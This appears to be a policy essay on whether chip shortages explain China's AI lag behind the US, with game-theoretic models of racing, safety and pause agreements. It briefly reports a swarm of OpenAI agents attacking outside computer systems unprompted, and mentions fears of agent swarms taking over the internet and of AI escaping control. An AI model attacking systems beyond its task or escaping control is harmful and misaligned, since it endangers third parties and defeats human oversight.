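The formula is also too simple because it assumes that all developers use compute equally well, which is untrue even among American ones. In Epoch AI's table, the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 is nearly eight times that of GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored almost three points lower. Grok 4 also used roughly 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only about two points higher. These figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI labels its estimates for the two American models speculative, but the errors would have to be enormous to remove the contrast between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

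Kimi K2 Thinking also provides a rough test of the formula. It used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, which implies a lag of 13 months. But OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher less than seven months earlier, so the formula overstated the lag by a factor of about two in this case. Research, design and distillation could plausibly explain the difference together, which is equivalent to a roughly fourfold gain in compute.

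The seven-to-one ratio compares the two countries' total compute. In each country, several companies divide that compute and repeat much of one another's work, so the ratio does not measure any one company's advantage.

### What developers say

Chinese developers most often name compute as their main problem. Speakers at the January conference where Lin made his remarks put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Later in the year, *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip that included visits to Moonshot and several other leading companies, concluded that compute shortages were holding these companies back. Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

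Executives have reasons to blame a shortage of chips. It is a more comfortable explanation than poor engineering, and it lets them suggest to investors that money will solve the problem. It also helps them argue for a larger share of Huawei's chips or for looser American export controls. People who visit a company's headquarters mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them.

Their behaviour is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Moonshot turned away paying subscribers, and Chinese companies accepted steep price rises for domestic chips and went to great trouble to obtain foreign ones. A company that lacked good ideas or data more than chips would have less reason to do this. But this behaviour shows that the companies are short of compute for the whole business, and they would use some of the extra chips to serve customers rather than for research.

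At the conference, Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent and formerly of OpenAI, agreed that China had to make better chips. But he also thought Chinese laboratories, though good at improving existing methods, lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to define new ones. The shortage of chips may be part of the reason, because a laboratory with enough chips for only a few large experiments will naturally choose safe ones.

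### Engineers, electricity and money

One comparison suggests that engineers are not China's main weakness, because a Chinese model scored slightly higher than an American one trained with the same amount of compute. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the next month, each took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. On Epoch AI's index, the Alibaba model scored 145 and the OpenAI model 140. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI designed its model to be small and cheap to run, and Alibaba may have learned from American models. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

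China may have fewer people who have run the largest experiments, and that could slow it down even if it obtained more chips. Nobody has measured this well. The effect would be hard to separate from that of the compute shortage, since engineers gain this experience by running large experiments.

A shortage of electricity is the easiest explanation to dismiss. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese developers could use in April would need about 4 gigawatts, and developers rent over a third of that capacity abroad. China has well over 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the country's power construction could help it narrow the gap. So far the benefit is limited. The Horinger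 site has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment and still falls far behind Colossus 2, partly because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

A shortage of money is a more serious rival explanation. Z.ai and MiniMax had between them less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget, and a start-up with more money could rent more chips at market prices, so for these companies a shortage of money is hard to distinguish from a shortage of chips. The country as a whole, however, seems to have plenty of money. Hart puts planned investment in computing at $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. A third of the annual sum would buy almost 900,000 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each, with about three times the computing power that all Chinese chip designers are expected to produce in 2026. China can pay for those chips, but American rules stop it from buying them. The $532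 billion figure comes from a minor news site, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were half as large.

Data and censorship don't explain the gap well either. DeepSeek had enough text to train V4, and political rules have little effect on programming or mathematics. A shortage of high-quality task environments for agents is harder to rule out.

### A test of the compute explanation

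The November rule on foreign data centres offers a test of the formula. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips abroad provide 36 percent of Chinese developers' compute. Losing all of them would multiply the deficit by about 1.6, which, with g at 12, would add roughly two months to the lag. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Evaluators' estimates of the lag already differ by more than two months, so only a series of results from the same private tests could show the change reliably.

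If the rented chips disappeared and the lag on those tests stayed the same through 2027, that would be evidence against compute as the binding constraint, unless Chinese developers had found other chips or learned more from American models. A company with idle chips and a persistent lag would be stronger evidence. A mild case already exists in China, where Moonshot almost certainly has less compute than ByteDance or Alibaba but has the leading open-weight model. Compute alone therefore cannot explain the ranking of Chinese companies.

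DeepSeek may provide a more direct test. Hart reports that the company plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal on paper to about 80,000 H100s, or four times what it reportedly has now. If DeepSeek's research compute grew much faster than that of its American rivals for a year or more, and its lag on private tests did not shrink, then something other than compute would be holding it back.

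## Consequences for the race argument

If a shortage of chips explains most of China's lag, that affects the usual American argument against slowing AI development. The argument has four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China is trying to take the lead.
3. If American developers slow down, China will take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.

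Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Just afterwards, in September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a short version of the race argument that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

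If a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back, the size of the American lead depends partly on the US government, which can tighten its controls on chipmaking machines, memory and rented chips or allow China more access to them. American developers could also slow down to do safety work and still finish ahead, provided the delay was shorter than their lead.

If Chinese developers instead made most of their progress by learning from American models and research, each new American model would soon help them improve their own. Racing would then widen the American lead less than expected, and an American slowdown would slow China too. American companies could widen the lead by restricting access to their models and methods more tightly.

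If censorship were the main limit, the Chinese government would be holding back its own developers, and Americans could slow down at little risk. This was half of the 2023 argument that there was no race, and evidence since then gives it little support.

Chips and learning from the leader both matter in a model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A country that trails makes this much progress each month:

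progress = r + δ × G

Here r is the follower's progress from its own research, G is its gap to the leader, and δ is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, a model that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.058, and δ is 10.6 percent. At first, learning from the leader adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014, so learning provides 81 percent of its progress.

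If the leader stopped, the follower would close the gap in under eight months at that speed. In the model it takes 12, because the follower slows down as the gap shrinks and there is less to learn. A follower with as much compute as the leader would take only 4.4 months. The 12 months is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose δ to fit it, so the 81 percent is not a measurement. The drop to 4.4 months is more informative because it shows how much extra time the follower's lack of chips gives the leader.

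### How a known lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

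A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which is then also the most it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two amounts are equal:

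s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e

If Δ is greater than e, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win, so the follower would reduce its safety and the leader would have to do the same. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity, to 0.4 in either case, would let the leader choose 0.5.

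People who disagree about export controls mostly disagree about the two terms in this formula. The controls lengthen the lead, but they may also make China more hostile. If they doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.25. But enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, so if it is already 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.25 to at least 0.4. The argument that controls will backfire is therefore strongest while relations are still fairly good.

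Knowing the size of the lead can be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 67 percent if everybody knows. A leader that discovers a close rival takes more risks. On this view, the many published measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models could do some harm, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

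They also note that the model leaves out uncertain estimates of capability, unequal levels of enmity and changes over time. It matters more here that the model leaves out the follower learning from the leader, as Chinese developers do when they distil American models, and the possibility that the nearest rival is in the same country. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic's lead is a few weeks, however far behind China is. Chip controls would not make either company more careful unless the American companies also agreed on limits.

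### Spending the lead

Amodei has supported chip controls for years, but he now wants the US lead for a different purpose. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he argued that controls would keep China from taking "a commanding lead on the global stage", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describing two scenarios for 2028 was still mainly about protecting the American advantage in compute.

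By September, Amodei also wanted American companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought "an extra year or two" of work on controlling AI could greatly reduce the danger. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, almost as employees do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to admitting the evaluators.

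*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay proposed that Washington sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling and remote access. The article also quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is true, and a plan that slows everyone while holding back Chinese rivals would suit a company that is ahead. But the plan would also slow Anthropic's own products, and Anthropic's commercial interest does not affect whether a longer lead leaves more time for safety.

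A more serious problem is that the lead is too short. Evaluators put it at roughly three to eight months, but Amodei wants a year or two. In Gan's example, a leader with a six-month lead could stop for 12 months, but would have no lead left at the end. Amodei proposes slowing down instead of stopping, which could last longer. But Gan finds that a follower will eventually overtake a leader who advances more slowly than the follower's own research, unless the leader finishes first. So one country can gain some time for safety by itself, but probably not as much as Amodei wants.

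It is also unclear whether American leaders want to use the lead for safety. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden administration aimed for the widest possible lead. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says Trump has shown no interest in a slowdown. Unless American leaders decide to use some of the lead for safety, chip controls make an American victory more likely but do little to make it safer.

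### Whether controls backfire

Critics of the export controls say that China has learned to do without American chips because of them. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, points to a $47.5 billion state chip fund set up in May 2024 and to city governments that require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

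China wanted its own chips long before 2022. As MERICS explains, the party has traditionally treated technology as a matter of national security, and American policy turned an existing goal into a necessity. The controls have therefore probably sped up Chinese self-reliance, but they also restrict the foreign machines and scarce memory on which its progress depends. Jordamøn overstates that progress in writing that China's most capable laboratory launches frontier models "on Chinese silicon", since there is still no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends. CSIS, which supports the controls, sensibly estimates that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

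The political damage is easier to see. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and the foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiang has a point, because a government has good reason to distrust advice to be careful from a country that openly hopes to stay ahead of it.

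American officials have added to the suspicion. According to Fudan University's account of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell the best chips to a country that could copy them and "leapfrog" the United States. China has also retaliated. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has given both sides leverage in the contest over export controls.

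Still, the hostility has not ended talks. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so this may not amount to much. But it happened four years after the first chip controls and one day after the new limits on rented chips took effect.

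### Chips as leverage for an agreement

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to secure a deal that binds both countries. Chips are an obvious thing to throttle, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier proposal, "Chips for Peace", that would use access to hardware to limit the spread of dangerous AI.

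Gan examines the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for such a deal. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, both countries would stop frontier development for five years. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

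Even during a pause, both countries would keep adding chips, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier faster each year. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. In month 19, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the deal worthwhile until month 32, still far short of five years, and doubling it would make the deal not worth signing.

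Those dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But Gan's model does point to a problem with using chips as a bargaining tool. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An unequal agreement is therefore easier to police, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse one. If Washington offered more chips in exchange for a pause, the agreement would be more attractive to Beijing but harder to enforce.

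Washington would also have to treat the controls as negotiable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that they "should not be up for negotiation", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), but the Trump administration bargained over them in trade talks. If Washington gives up a control for a trade concession, it cannot also use that control to obtain a safety agreement.

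Some chips would also be worth little to Beijing. It kept out H200s that Washington had agreed to license, so an offer of more might fail. In 2025 it asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, so those would probably be a better offer. Inspection methods are another obstacle, since Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests starting with less, by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing research.

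### What China is trying to do

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will rule the world, calling it "a false narrative". Rendall and colleagues focus instead on China's intentions, arguing that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

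Some Chinese companies want to build such systems. Liang Wenfeng has made AGI DeepSeek's mission and thought in 2025 that it might be only two years away, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that year that AI would "march toward" a superintelligence that could keep improving itself (NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). By November 2026, Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

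The Chinese government has usually talked about applications of AI. In early 2025 a vice-premier said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which The Economist read as a rebuke to the American approach. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes a policy of using specialised AI across the economy, where it brings returns sooner than pursuing AGI would. Beijing has kept 600,000 H200s from its own developers, which fits this policy. It would be unlikely to do so if it believed that AGI was two years away and would settle the contest. It seems to expect a long competition in which dependence on American chips is the greater danger.

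Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes official safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 that discuss the risk. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a newer one includes a warning that AI may start to accelerate its own progress. A February 2026 China Daily article, *Superintelligence development*, said it would be better "to slow down a bit" than to rush into irreversible danger.

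According to jacquesthibs, a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with aims contrary to what people expect, and that the human race might not survive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about the danger. However, the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

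Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier, and the state is helping them without yet making AGI an overriding goal. If Beijing came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might start the race that Americans think is already under way. Leicht and Singer are more hopeful. They think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown reflects its quarrel with Washington and may soften as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

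### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The danger of rushing has to be weighed against the danger of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end in American defeat, in war, or in humans losing control of AI. In the last case, it would hardly matter which country had built the system. Anthropic replies that democracies have to lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without being aggressive abroad, and that only aggression makes it a threat to other countries. The distinction is fair, but past restraint is weak evidence of how any government, including the American one, would behave with a decisive advantage.

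In the Armstrong model, suppose enmity is 0.8, so that an American success is worth 1 to the United States and a Chinese success only 0.2. If racing guarantees an American win at a safety level of 0.5, its expected value is 0.5. Suppose slowing down gives each country an even chance of winning, with a safety level of 0.9 for the Americans and 0.5 for the Chinese. The expected value is again 0.5 (half of 0.9, plus half of 0.5 × 0.2). Even with this much enmity, racing is better in this example only if slowing down would make an American defeat more likely than not.

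### Before or after Chinese chip independence

The value of chip controls depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to decide the contest. Chinese chip output should stay far below Nvidia's until at least 2028, and probably until 2030. If decisive AI arrives before then, Washington will still be able to restrict much of China's compute, and the Chinese chip industry that the controls encouraged will develop too late to matter. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have given the United States a lead of a few years but also helped create a rival with its own supply chain, over which export controls would give Washington little leverage.

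Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, experts' midpoint estimate for AI that could outperform people at nearly all tasks was 2047, but many experts now expect it within a decade. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Early dates have become more plausible as AI has begun to speed up its own development. This strengthens the case for controls and weakens the worry about Chinese self-reliance.

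A fast finish would also make each month of the lead more valuable. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the leader goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing all human experts in 18 months, and makes half of that progress in the last three months. A rival that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished.

### A rival that stays behind

Chinese models can do harm without being the best. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of the harm it could do if misused. About four months after Mythos 5, Britain's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to it at hacking, and anyone can download Kimi. The lead therefore gives American companies and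 their customers a few months to repair vulnerable software before criminals can get a similar model without restrictions.

Armed forces do not need the world's best model either. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and that automated decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, a very long American lead would create a risk that a frightened rival hands more of those decisions to machines. Some of that fear may be misplaced. They cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent.

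China could erase the lead by stealing an American model, because it would then need only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. American companies keep the size of their models secret, but one as large as Kimi K3, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit in the memory of about 30 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei should finish about 320,000 of those chips in 2026, enough in principle to run about 10,000 copies.
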